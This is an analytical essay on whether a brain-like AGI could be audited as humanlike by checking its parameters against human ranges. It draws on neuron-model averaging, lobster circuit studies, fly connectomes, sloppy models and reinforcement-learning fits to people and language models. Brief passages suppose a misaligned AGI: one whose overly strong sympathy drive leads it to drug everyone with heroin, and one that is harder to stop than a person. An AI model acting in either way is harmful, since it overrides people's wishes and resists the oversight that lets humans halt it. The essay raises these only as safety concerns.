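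The chip's speed helps with some real-time tasks. In *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, Stradmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2026) connected a chip to two microphones and a motor that turned a model owl towards a clap. The sound reached one microphone up to 149 microseconds before the other, and neurons with a time constant of 15 microseconds could easily detect the difference. Multiplied by 1,000, that time constant is 15 milliseconds, which is normal for a biological neuron. Biological neurons with that time constant need special mechanisms to detect such short delays. The chip's neurons therefore matched biological ones after conversion but had a different effect, because the sound had not been sped up too. The chip produced its answer half a millisecond after the clap, then waited 200 milliseconds before listening again, which is more than three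 minutes in converted time.

A person would be far too slow to teach such a chip. If it copied behavioural-timescale plasticity at 10,000 times biological speed, the window of about 4 seconds for linking two events would shrink to 0.4 milliseconds. If the chip did something good and its teacher smiled one second later, almost three hours would have passed in the chip's converted time, too late to change the synapses responsible. Engineers could record a lecture and play it to the chip 10,000 times faster, but they couldn't do this with a conversation, because what the teacher says next depends on how the chip has just replied.

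## Can every setting be in range while the whole system is not?

Suppose researchers had settled the units and the clocks, and could state a human range for each of 50 quantities. An auditor might then approve a machine after checking that each of its 50 values was within its human range, without knowing whether any person has all 50 values together. The combinations found in real people make up a *joint region*, which can be irregular in shape and much smaller than the region the 50 ranges allow.

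### Almost nobody is normal in every respect

Let each range cover the middle 95% of people, and suppose that the quantities are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. The chance that a randomly chosen person is inside all n ranges is then

0.95ⁿ

The chance that a person is in range on every quantity is about 60% for 10 quantities and about 8% for 50. The average person would be out of range on two or three of the 50. An auditor who required all 50 to be in range would reject about 92% of the people whose measurements set the ranges.

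She could widen the ranges. For 95% of people to pass all 50, each range would have to cover 99.9% of people, which for a bell curve means about 3.3 standard deviations either side of the average instead of 2. But even the narrower ranges let in some very strange machines, such as one that is 1.5 standard deviations above the human average on all 50 quantities. Each value is ordinary by itself, since about one person in 15 has a higher one. To see how unusual the combination is, we can add up the squares of the 50 deviations, which gives 50 × 1.5² = 112.5. Among people this sum averages 50, and only about one person in a million would exceed 112.5.

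A machine with the average human value on everything is also unlike anyone. Its sum is 0, while 95% of people have sums between about 32 and 71. This difference could be harmless or matter a great deal, depending on how the quantities work together.

Correlated quantities cause a different problem. Suppose that height and arm span both average 175 cm in some group, with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and that the correlation between them is 0.95 (invented but plausible figures). Someone 185.5 cm tall is within the human range, and so is someone with an arm span of 164.5 cm. Both figures are 1.5 standard deviations from the average. But the difference between a person's height and arm span has a standard deviation of

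7 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 2.2 cm

so a person with both measurements, and hence a difference of 21 cm, would be more than nine standard deviations from normal. If the bell curve holds that far out, nobody who has ever lived had that combination.

Some brain quantities are correlated too, though less tightly. In the 94 volunteers of van den Bosch and colleagues, dopamine synthesis had a correlation of up to 0.79 between pairs of parts of the striatum. A person 1.5 standard deviations above average in the first part and 1.5 below in the second has a gap of 3 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.79, about one person in half a million would have a gap at least that large in that direction.

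The auditor could use the joint region instead, but describing it takes far more data. For 50 quantities there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 correlations, and researchers can estimate a correlation only by measuring both quantities in the same people. With 50 people or fewer, at least one combination of the quantities will not vary within the sample, so the next person measured would wrongly appear to be outside the human range. The existing human measurements mostly come from different people. Neuron counts come from postmortem brains, dopamine scans from healthy volunteers, and fast dopamine recordings from surgical patients.

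### An average neuron that behaves like none of them

Even a complete set of correlations can mislead if the joint region is curved. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, demonstrated this with single neurons. They began with a real one, which they could identify in every crab. Neurons of this kind fire in a characteristic pattern, yet across 22 preparations three of its potassium conductances each varied three- to fourfold. (A conductance measures how easily a current of some ion crosses the cell's membrane.)

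The researchers tested how such variation affects averages by building 2,000 model neurons, each with random values for five conductances. In 164 of the models, the voltage rose and fell slowly, with exactly one spike at each peak. The researchers treated these 164 as if they were recordings of the same neuron in different animals. They averaged each conductance across the 164, and a new model neuron built from those averages fired three spikes at each peak.

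| Model neuron | Sodium conductance | Potassium conductance (one of three types) | Spikes per peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second example | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Third example | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Built from the average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough potassium current to reset the voltage after the first and enough sodium current to start the second. A neuron short of either fires only once. On a graph of sodium current against potassium current, the one-spike neurons therefore form an L, and their average lies in the empty space between the arms. Of 500 further models within about one standard deviation of that average, allowing for correlations, only 28% fired exactly one spike.

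Someone who looked at each conductance separately would not notice this, because each one just tends to be low. Averaging did work for the models that fired two or more spikes. The researchers averaged simulated neurons, so the experiment proves that averaging can fail but doesn't show how often it fails in real brains.

Motives could have an L-shaped region too. Suppose nobody in a town steals, because everyone has too little greed or too little daring. A machine with the town's average greed and average daring would be in range on both, but it might have enough of each to steal.

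### Different lobsters, similar rhythms

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied whole circuits in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. A small group of neurons in the lobster produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. The researchers simplified this circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving neuron. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

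About 20% of the simulated circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers recorded the rhythm in 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of it, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobster average, and 452,516 circuits (2.2% of all those simulated) passed. This test also checks each feature against its own range, so about half of the real lobsters would fail it if the features were independent. The true failure rate is probably lower because several features are calculated from one another.

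The circuits that passed differed greatly inside. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm. Across the successful circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength the researchers had tried, from zero to the maximum. The seventh, between two of the follower neurons, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. The researchers also picked a circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 circuits that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features. Even among these, most synapse strengths varied over the full range.

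A circuit can behave abnormally even when each of its neurons behaves normally on its own. Every model neuron behaved like some real lobster neuron when both were isolated, yet nearly 98% of the circuits built from these model neurons failed to produce a normal rhythm. Circuits with identical synapses could behave quite differently because their neurons differed. The 98% figure is not an estimate of how often circuits with realistic parts would fail, because the model's synapse strengths probably covered a wider range than those in real lobsters.

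A system can behave abnormally even when each of its settings is in the human range, and an unusual value in one setting can make up for an unusual value in another. Suppose that a circuit's response is its excitation divided by its inhibition, and that in people both range from 8 to 12 but rise and fall together, so everyone's response is close to 1. A machine with excitation of 12 and inhibition of 8 is in range on both, but its response is 1.5. If both were 20, they would be far out of range, but the response would be 1, as in people. Similarly, rescaling a network's learning rate together with its weights can compensate exactly for the change in the weights.

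Real neurons seem to do something like this. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes evidence that neurons adjust their ion channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target. But researchers dispute how far the lobster result applies to real animals. *Models wagging the dog* (Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues) questions whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. The crab measurements partly answer this, because they show large differences between real neurons, though only in a few conductances.

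A later study of a similar model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that some parts are also freer to vary than others. If its result holds more widely, an auditor should worry more about the properties of individual neurons than about the connections between them.

### What a complete wiring diagram leaves open

An auditor might hope a more detailed list would solve the problem. The most detailed structural list of a nervous system so far is a connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them.

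Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections taken from measured wiring. The wiring didn't reveal how quickly each type of neuron responds, what its resting voltage is or how strong a single synapse is. By assuming that neurons of the same type are alike, the researchers reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. They then set these numbers by training the model to detect movement in video clips. They repeated the training 50 times and reached a different solution each time.

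They compared the ten models that did best at the task with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Each neuron in this system responds more strongly to either brightening or darkening, and the typical prediction across the models was correct for all 32 cell types whose response was known. The models also identified the known motion-detecting neurons. This is impressive because the researchers built them without recordings of neural activity.

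Both the wiring and the task contributed to the models' predictions. With the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the models still predicted well whether each neuron preferred brightening or darkening, but not which direction of movement it preferred. Models given only the connections between cell types, without the wiring of individual cells, predicted poorly even after training.

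Even with both, one type of neuron came out in three different ways. In real flies this neuron responds to upward movement.

| Neuron's response in the model | Average error at the task |
|---|---|
| Upward movement (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward movement | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The models that got the neuron's preferred direction backwards had the same wiring as the others and did the task almost equally well, with an error less than 0.4% higher. The researchers could remove the ambiguity with one more fact, the neuron's preference for upward movement. When they kept only the models with that preference, those models also got two of the neurons that feed it right.

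In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the same problem in theory. They trained one network, the student, to reproduce the activity of another, the teacher. The two networks had the same connections, but their neurons and synapses had different properties. They found that the connections were often not enough to determine the activity.

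Suppose a single neuron excites itself through one synapse, so that at each step its activity is multiplied by g. A wiring diagram would include the synapse but not the value of g. If g is 0.9, the activity falls to 35% of its starting level in ten steps. If g is 1.1, it grows to 259%. But anyone who records the neuron at two successive steps can find g by dividing the second activity by the first. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found something similar in large networks. According to the summary of a 2024 van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar on their work, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity that the wiring diagram leaves, and the theory can suggest which neurons to record.

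The less detailed a description of a network is, the more of the network's behavior it leaves undetermined. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, simulated the 2,825 neurons at the core of a fly larva's brain and compared them with scrambled versions that kept the number and strength of the connections but changed which neurons they joined. The scrambled networks had much the same overall response as the original, but they sent inputs to different places. This preprint describes a simplified simulation, not recordings from larvae, but its result is relevant because a list of human settings would also consist mostly of totals and averages, such as neuron counts and typical synapse strengths. In the simulation, such quantities determined roughly how strongly the network responded but not where signals went.

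Nobody has a complete human connectome, and the designers of a brain-like AGI wouldn't copy one anyway. But if the fly's million and a half measured connections still allow a neuron to work backwards, 50 matched settings are unlikely to determine what a mind does.

### Is any list complete?

The fly model left out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, which its makers knew about. There may also be quantities that nobody has thought of. One way to look for them would be to find people who match on every quantity in the list and compare their behavior. If two such people differ much more from each other than each does from one day to the next, either the list is missing something or their experiences differed.

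This method can't find anything that all people share. A study of why people differ in kindness could not show that having a body or a childhood helps, because all its volunteers had both. A machine might have neither, so the things the list tends to leave out could be the most important differences between a human and a machine.

Innate knowledge may be a large omission. Byrnes argues that the cortex and several other regions, which together make up more than 90% of the brain's volume, learn from scratch. If this is right, a designer could start a machine's weights at random without losing anything human.

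*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists supporters and opponents of the view, in a summary Byrnes calls caricatured. He counts Randall O'Reilly as a supporter and says that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who have both built AI systems inspired by the cortex, would probably agree with most or all of it. He also cites a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms, which divides the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains in a similar way. The opponents include evolutionary psychologists, who believe in specialised modules shaped by evolution, and Joshua Tenenbaum, who models thought as a kind of probabilistic computer program. They also include people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining". In their view, the cortex resembles a network that evolution has already trained, so it can do useful things from the start and then improves with experience.

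Byrnes's main argument is that if the cortex learns from scratch to sort what it sees into patterns, genes can't specify in advance which neurons will end up representing a swooping bird. Yet mice flee from a dark shape that expands overhead, so he infers that the reaction uses a separate, innate detector in the brainstem. He also thinks newborn babies look at faces because of a mechanism in the brainstem.

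His opponents can accept that the brainstem does these things and still say that the cortex has innate contents. They can also reject his starting point, because if evolution has given the cortex some of its categories, the genes can connect a reaction to something fixed. An ability that appears early in life is therefore weak evidence for either side until someone shows which part of the brain produces it. Evidence that experience changes the cortex doesn't settle the question either, since a pretrained network also changes as it learns.

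If the opponents are right, the starting weights are also quantities to match. The human genome can't specify each one separately. It has about 3 billion letters, which could store at most 6 billion bits, while the neocortex alone has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Even if the genome did nothing else, that would be only one bit for every 25,000 synapses. Any innate content must therefore come from much more compact rules, which researchers might be able to copy but would first have to discover.

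How much the starting weights matter also depends on what the agent experiences afterwards. Two lever agents with a learning rate of 0.1 might start by valuing the left lever at 0 and 0.6. If both keep pulling it and get the same rewards, the gap between their values shrinks by a tenth with each pull, to 0.21 after ten pulls and 0.003 after fifty. But if a third agent starts at −1, has another lever worth 0.2, and always chooses the lever it values most, it will never pull the left lever and so never learn that −1 was wrong. An innate fear could last a lifetime in this way, even though all the agent's settings are the same as its neighbour's.

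### If most combinations don't matter

The lobster results suggest a reply. If so many different circuits can produce the same rhythm, perhaps a machine only has to match people on the few combinations of quantities that affect behaviour.

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, provide the best-known evidence that most combinations matter very little. They took 17 published models of biological processes, such as body clocks, metabolism and cell signalling, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters each. They calculated how much each model's behaviour changes when its parameters move a little from their published values. Close to those values, the change is roughly

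C = λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + …

Here C is the change in behaviour, each u is the distance moved along one combination of parameters, and its λ measures how strongly the behaviour responds to that combination. If we tolerate a change of size C, we can move a distance of √(C/λ) along that combination. So if one λ is a million times smaller than another, we can move a thousand times further in that direction before the change in behaviour reaches C.

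In all but one of the 17 models, the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest. Such models are called "sloppy". In the example with excitation and inhibition, multiplying both by the same factor has no effect on the response, but changing their ratio has a large effect.

A model can predict how a system will behave even when very little is known about any of its parameters. Researchers used just 68 data points from 14 experiments to fit the 48 parameters of an earlier model of how cells respond to growth signals. The fit left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, but the model still made precise predictions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

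That property helps someone who starts from behaviour, but it is a problem for the auditor, who starts from a list of ranges for the individual parts. Gutenkunst and colleagues asked how precisely one would have to measure the parameters directly to predict as well as the fitted model did. For one prediction, which involved 24 parameters, all 24 had to be known to within about 25%. The researchers then supposed that 23 of them had been measured very precisely, while the last was known only to within a factor of 1,000. For about 18 of the 24 parameters, leaving just that one so uncertain made the prediction useless.

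Human ranges can be that wide. The discounting questionnaire covers a roughly 1,600-fold range of k. If a machine's behaviour depended on k as strongly as the cell's did on those 18 parameters, knowing only that k was in the human range would be about as bad as not having measured it.

The auditor has no obvious shortlist of important combinations to check. The λs are spread fairly evenly across their enormous range (on a logarithmic scale), with no clear gap between combinations that matter and those that don't. The important combinations usually involve many parameters at once, and finding them requires a working model of the whole system. For a humanlike mind, that model would be a large part of the theory that Byrnes's hard argument requires. These 17 models describe chemistry inside cells, so we can only guess whether minds are sloppy in the same way.

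Another difficulty is that a combination may be unimportant only in some situations. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that the relevant mechanisms vary from one experiment to another. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) similarly notes that two neurons with very different parameters can behave identically in isolation but respond differently and unpredictably to the same disturbance.

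In ordinary conditions, the machine with 20 units of excitation and 20 of inhibition responds just like a person with 10 and 10. If something adds 4 units of inhibition to both, the person's response drops from 1 to 10/14, or 0.71, while the machine's drops only to 20/24, or 0.83. If the added inhibition is what normally stops an action, the machine will be harder to stop than the person, and nobody could have discovered this by watching the two in ordinary conditions.

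## Can people and machines be compared through their behaviour instead?

Psychologists can estimate people's learning rates from behaviour alone. They give people a task with rewards, record the choices, and work out which settings would make those choices most likely. Researchers can do the same with any machine and compare its settings with people's. This avoids converting synapses into weights or serotonin into a discount factor. It also works with large samples of healthy people, whereas most of the fast dopamine recordings came from a few surgical patients.

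### Fitting five choices

Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) used a typical task of this kind in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two pictures, one of which was more likely to win them a dollar. The researchers assumed that people choose roughly as the lever agent does, starting from values of zero, and estimated each person's learning rate α and inverse temperature β.

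In the hypothetical example below, a volunteer makes five choices. The last two columns give the probability of each choice for two lever agents that were given the same outcomes. Both have a β of 3.

| Trial | Choice | Reward | Probability if α = 0.1 | Probability if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 4 | Left | 1 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
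| 5 | Left | Not needed | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| All five | | | 0.045 | 0.077 |

On the second trial, for example, the agent with an α of 0.5 assigns a value of 0.5 to left and 0 to right, so it picks left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3 × 0.5)), or 0.82. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. That chance is about 1.7 times higher with an α of 0.5 than with an α of 0.1, so 0.5 fits this volunteer better. In practice, a computer searches for the combination of α and β that makes the choices most likely.

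Five choices are far too few to estimate two settings reliably, so Schaaf and colleagues collected 160 from each person. Many researchers also use hierarchical fitting, which pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, because extreme estimates are often due to chance.

### Keen or consistent?

As with rewards in dollars and cents, a lever agent with a β of 3 and rewards of 1 behaves exactly like one with the same α, a β of 0.03 and rewards of 100, so no amount of data could distinguish them. If α is 0.5, for example, β times the value of the left option is 1.5 for both agents after one win on the left, so both pick left again 82% of the time.

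For a machine, we could look up both numbers in the code. For a person, we know how much money a win paid but not how much it mattered to them. Let ρ be the size of the reward as the person feels it. We can infer only the product βρ from their choices. A keen but erratic person (ρ = 2, β = 1.5) would behave exactly like a lukewarm but consistent one (ρ = 1, β = 3).

Researchers usually deal with this by fixing one of the two numbers and estimating the other. Schaaf and colleagues count a win as 1 and estimate β. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, leave β out of their learning model and estimate "reward sensitivity" instead. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) uses "reward sensitivity" as the name for β. So two papers can use different names for the same number,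 and under either name, a low value could come from noisy choices or from indifference to the reward.

The learning rate doesn't have this problem, because it is a fraction of the prediction error and the unit cancels out. Ratios between sensitivities don't have it either. If someone's sensitivity is 4 for punishments and 2 for rewards, changing the unit changes both numbers but not their ratio. Loss aversion, which Mkrtchian and colleagues measured with a gambling task, is a ratio of this kind. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, someone with a loss aversion of 2 would accept an even chance of losing £10 only if they could gain at least £20.

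### The strength of sympathy

The same problem affects innate drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two of them. A person gets "Sympathy Reward" from thinking that a friend feels pleasure, and the reward turns negative if the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" is the special case in which the friend is thinking about that person. Byrnes would consider putting versions of both into an AGI.

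He doesn't know how strong they should be. If Sympathy Reward were overwhelmingly strong, he would expect the AGI to maximise pleasure ruthlessly, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. If it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. The optimist in his dialogue concludes that some range of strengths in between should have an effect without overriding every other motive. The pessimist replies that the argument isn't conclusive and doesn't help much if nobody knows the right setting, and the optimist admits that this is an open question.

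A Sympathy Reward strength of 5 means nothing by itself, so there is no equivalent value to look for in people. If a designer multiplies all of a lever agent's rewards by ten and divides its β by ten, the agent makes the same choices, even though its Sympathy Reward is ten times larger. Only the ratio of Sympathy Reward to the agent's other rewards could be matched to a range found in people.

Researchers might estimate such a ratio from choices between money for oneself and money for a friend. A volunteer can either keep k dollars or have her friend receive $10. Let w be how much she values a dollar for the friend compared with a dollar for herself. Then

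P(friend gets $10) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(10w − k)))

If she picks each option half the time when k is 6, w must be 0.6. With a β of 1, she would choose the friend's $10 73% of the time when k is 5 and 27% of the time when k is 7. Counting the money in cents would change β to 0.01 but leave w at 0.6.

However, w would also reflect motives other than sympathy. The volunteer might give because she likes being thanked, expects a favour in return or grew up in a family that shared everything. Making the gift anonymous would remove some of these motives, but perhaps not Approval Reward, since Byrnes thinks people also take pride in how they would look to an imagined observer. Even a measure of sympathy alone would describe her motives after a lifetime of learning, whereas the designer has to choose the strength of an innate reward before any learning happens.

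The ratio also depends on who benefits. Byrnes points out that some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't. He worries that an AGI might care no more about people than most of us care about bacteria, or might spend resources on the "welfare" of teddy bears. A comparison would therefore need separate human ranges for friends, strangers, enemies and animals.

Some human ratios would have no counterpart in a machine. An AGI might never be hungry or have any use for money, so nobody could compare its sympathy with its hunger or its desire for money. The ratio of sympathy to approval is more promising, because Byrnes would include both. To measure it, researchers would need choices where the two conflict, such as whether to tell a friend that her business plan will fail. The truth would help her, but she might not like the person who told her.

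### Do people keep the same settings?

If people's fitted settings change a lot from month to month, a human range describes test results more than it describes people. Researchers check this by testing the same people twice and calculating the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the estimates that comes from lasting differences between people.

Schaaf and colleagues tested people twice, five weeks apart. They used data from 69 people for the ordinary two-option task and from 47 others for a reversal task, in which the better option changed from time to time. Their model had separate learning rates for gains and losses. They also simulated volunteers whose settings never changed, to see how high the correlations between the two sessions could be given the limited number of choices.

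| Setting | Ordinary task, people | Ordinary task, simulated | Reversal task, people | Reversal task, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Learning rate for gains | 0.22 | 0.62 | About 0 | 0.58 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The simulated volunteers' results show that the tasks could have detected stable settings at least moderately well. The real people's correlations were lower in every row. The same people also completed personality questionnaires, which had correlations between 0.67 and 0.93.

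Low correlations between sessions make the measured human range misleadingly wide. If lasting differences account for only 22% of the variance in people's measured learning rates, the standard deviation of their long-term averages is √0.22, or about 47%, of the standard deviation in a single session. A machine's learning rate could then fall within the measured range but be more extreme than almost anyone's long-term average.

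Results also depend on how researchers fit the model. In the ordinary task, the correlation for the inverse temperature was 0.08 instead of 0.42 when a simpler method fitted the same choices separately for each person.

Mkrtchian and colleagues got better results from 50 people tested twice, two weeks apart. In a task with four options, the correlations between sessions were 0.60 for the learning rate from rewards and 0.63 for the learning rate from punishments. They rose to 0.71 and 0.85 when the researchers fitted the model to both sessions together. The shorter gap may have helped, but the task and the model were also different.

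These volunteers' settings still revealed little about them as individuals. With each person's settings from the first session, the model gave an average probability of 42% to that person's choices in the second session, compared with 25% for guessing. But the group's average settings did about equally well. In the gambling task, by contrast, a person's own settings predicted their later choices clearly better than the group's average did. The correlation was 0.68 for loss aversion and 0.78 for risk aversion.

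Other studies also found that trade-offs between motives are more stable than learning rates. In *EMOTICOM*, a set of psychological tests published in 2016, the correlation between sessions was 0.15 for the learning rate from wins and −0.27 for the learning rate from losses. Its social tasks had much higher correlations, with 0.64 for how often people stole in a version of the prisoner's dilemma and 0.71 for how much they offered in an ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer. In *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict*, a setting for how strongly people weigh an unpleasant experience against a reward had a correlation of 0.84 over two to three weeks, compared with 0.54 for the consistency of their choices.

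This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to measure the strength of sympathy, although none of these tasks isolates it. For example, someone might make a generous offer in an ultimatum game only because they fear the other player will reject a low one.

Practice changes the settings too. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* reports that people's average sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first session and a session three days later, then levelled off. Anyone comparing a machine with these people would have to decide which session to use. A machine that keeps no memory between sessions might count as a beginner every time, unless it was trained on thousands of descriptions of the task.

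### Three tasks, three learning rates

A person's learning rate depends on the task, even on a single day. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session (*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*). The table shows the average learning rate from rewards in each task.

| Task | What the volunteer learns | Average learning rate | Standard deviation |
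|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | Which of two flowers each of four butterflies prefers, with misleading feedback 30% of the time | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Boxes | Which of two boxes has coins, when the answer changes without warning | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Buttons | Which of three buttons goes with each of two to five pictures, with reliable feedback | 0.07 | 0.18 |

If the human range of learning rates is the average plus or minus two standard deviations, it runs from 0.04 to 0.40 in the butterfly task and from 0.55 to 0.99 in the box task. A machine with the same learning rate in both tasks would therefore fall outside the human range in at least one of them, even though both ranges come from the same people.

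The high figure for the boxes makes sense, since fast learning helps when the right answer keeps changing. The figure for the buttons is probably low because the model for that task also included working memory, which can account for much of the fast learning and leave only the slow part for the learning rate.

Eckstein and colleagues found only weak signs that people keep their rank from one task to the next, with the fastest learners in one also the fastest in another. After allowing for age, and on a scale where 1 would be a perfect prediction, how fast people learned from rewards in the butterfly task predicted their learning rate in the box task with a coefficient of 0.13 and in the button task with a coefficient of 0.23. Learning rates in the box and button tasks did not predict each other (−0.07). For the randomness of people's choices, the coefficients for the same three pairs of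 tasks were 0.28, 0.19 and 0.04. When the researchers simulated learners who kept the same settings in every task, each task did predict the others, so the method could have detected consistent people.

In the box task, the learning rate from failures fell until about age 13 to 15 and then rose, while in the button task it rose into early adulthood. A researcher who used only one task could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether a machine learns from failure more like a child or an adult.

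### Illness and stress

Psychiatrists hope to use fitted settings to understand mental illness. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 papers with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of whom had a mood or anxiety disorder. No setting appeared in all 27 papers, because the studies used different tasks and models.

Pike and Robinson first did a conventional meta-analysis, averaging the published settings. Patients had a lower inverse temperature than other people, by about 0.22 standard deviations, but their learning rates did not clearly differ. They point out that the inverse temperature combines noise, exploration and sensitivity to outcomes, so even this difference could have several explanations.

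They then tried to make all the studies comparable. They used each participant's fitted model to simulate the choices that person might have made in five standard tasks, then fitted the same set of models to all the simulated choices. This time the difference in inverse temperature almost disappeared. Instead, patients had a higher learning rate from punishments, by 0.11 standard deviations.

The simulations assume that a person would use the same settings in a new task, which the results from Eckstein and colleagues make doubtful. The reported confidence interval of 0.107 to 0.108 also looks far too narrow for a study of about 3,000 people, because researchers can shrink it by simulating more choices. Even if the difference is real, it is so small that a randomly chosen patient would have a higher punishment learning rate than a randomly chosen healthy person only about 53% of the time.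 A machine that closely matched healthy people on this setting could therefore match people with depression or anxiety about as well.

If settings change with circumstances, it may be possible to predict one from the other. *Stress, noradrenaline, and realistic prediction of mouse behaviour using reinforcement learning* (2008) tried this with mice in a simple conditioning task called the hole-box. An artificial neural network used information about each mouse's stress, anxiety-related traits, earlier performance and any treatment that affected its neuromodulators to choose three settings of a simple learning model: the learning rate, the balance between exploring and sticking with what works, and the discount factor. With these settings, the model successfully predicted the mouse's behaviour.

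This comes closer to a conversion rule than most of the human research, because it starts from an animal's state and ends with a learning algorithm's settings. But its inputs were experimental conditions and traits, not noradrenaline concentrations, and the settings might not apply to another task.

### Language models as volunteers

Researchers now fit models of this kind to AI systems. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 a text game in which a space explorer looks for gold on two planets. Each prompt listed the results of earlier trips, and the language model replied with X or Y. As in DeepMind's network with frozen weights, any learning had to happen without weight changes. Each language model played 200 games of 100 trips in each condition. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 already had successors when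 the paper came out.

When both planets had gold 25% of the time, the language models usually kept choosing the same one. With the least random output settings, they chose one planet on at least 80% of trips in at least 90% of games. People in an earlier study split their choices fairly evenly. The averages don't show this difference. In one condition, DeepSeek chose each planet half the time on average, much as people did, but the standard deviation was about 0.45 between games, compared with 0.18 between people, because DeepSeek stuck to X in some games and Y in others.

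The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 in this version of the game, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one planet had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%. The inverse temperature was almost always just under 5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose too consistently.

The behaviour supports the description "too consistently", but the fitted inverse temperature adds little evidence because the fitting capped it at 5. The true value was probably far higher. A planet that has gold 25% of the time should have an estimated value of about 0.25, and an untried planet has a value of 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the lever agent would switch planets about 22% of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only about 3% of failures in the least random condition, a rate that would require an inverse temperature of about 14.

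A value of 5 is also not high by human standards. Schaaf and colleagues allowed values up to 20, and the simulated volunteers they modelled on their participants averaged 5.25. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but a cap of 5 would have been too low for about half of those simulated volunteers. Wang and colleagues did not fit their model to people. The reward unit again complicates the comparison, because the prompt promised 100 coins for a win but the reported totals count a win as 1. If the analysis had counted coins, the cap of 5 would have corresponded to 0.05.

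Language models also have a software setting called temperature, which divides the scores of possible next words before a softmax rule turns them into probabilities. Raising it from 1 to 2 therefore halves the inverse temperature in the code. In the game with equal odds, the highest temperature made DeepSeek switch after about 15% of failures, up from at most 4%, but the fitted inverse temperature stayed just under 5 because of the cap. The fitted inverse temperature has the same formula as the one in the code, but it acts on the estimated values of planets instead of scores for words.

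A different model might describe these choices better. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its result, which could also change the estimated learning rates. The best model for people can also differ from the lever agent. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* notes that in three studies of reversal tasks, including the one by Schaaf and colleagues, the best model also changed the value of the option the person had not chosen. If people and a machine need different models, fitting the same simple model to both can produce matching numbers that mean different things.

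We can find out what a fitted number means by fitting the model to something we already understand. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fitted the same choice models to people, to language models, and to simple algorithms with known settings. If changing an algorithm's real setting doesn't change the estimate, we shouldn't use that estimate to compare a person with a machine.

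### Equal scores from different strengths

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a task that separates two skills, choosing which buttons to press and drawing the right conclusion from the results. One of the four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some temporarily blocked, and then says which one is biased.

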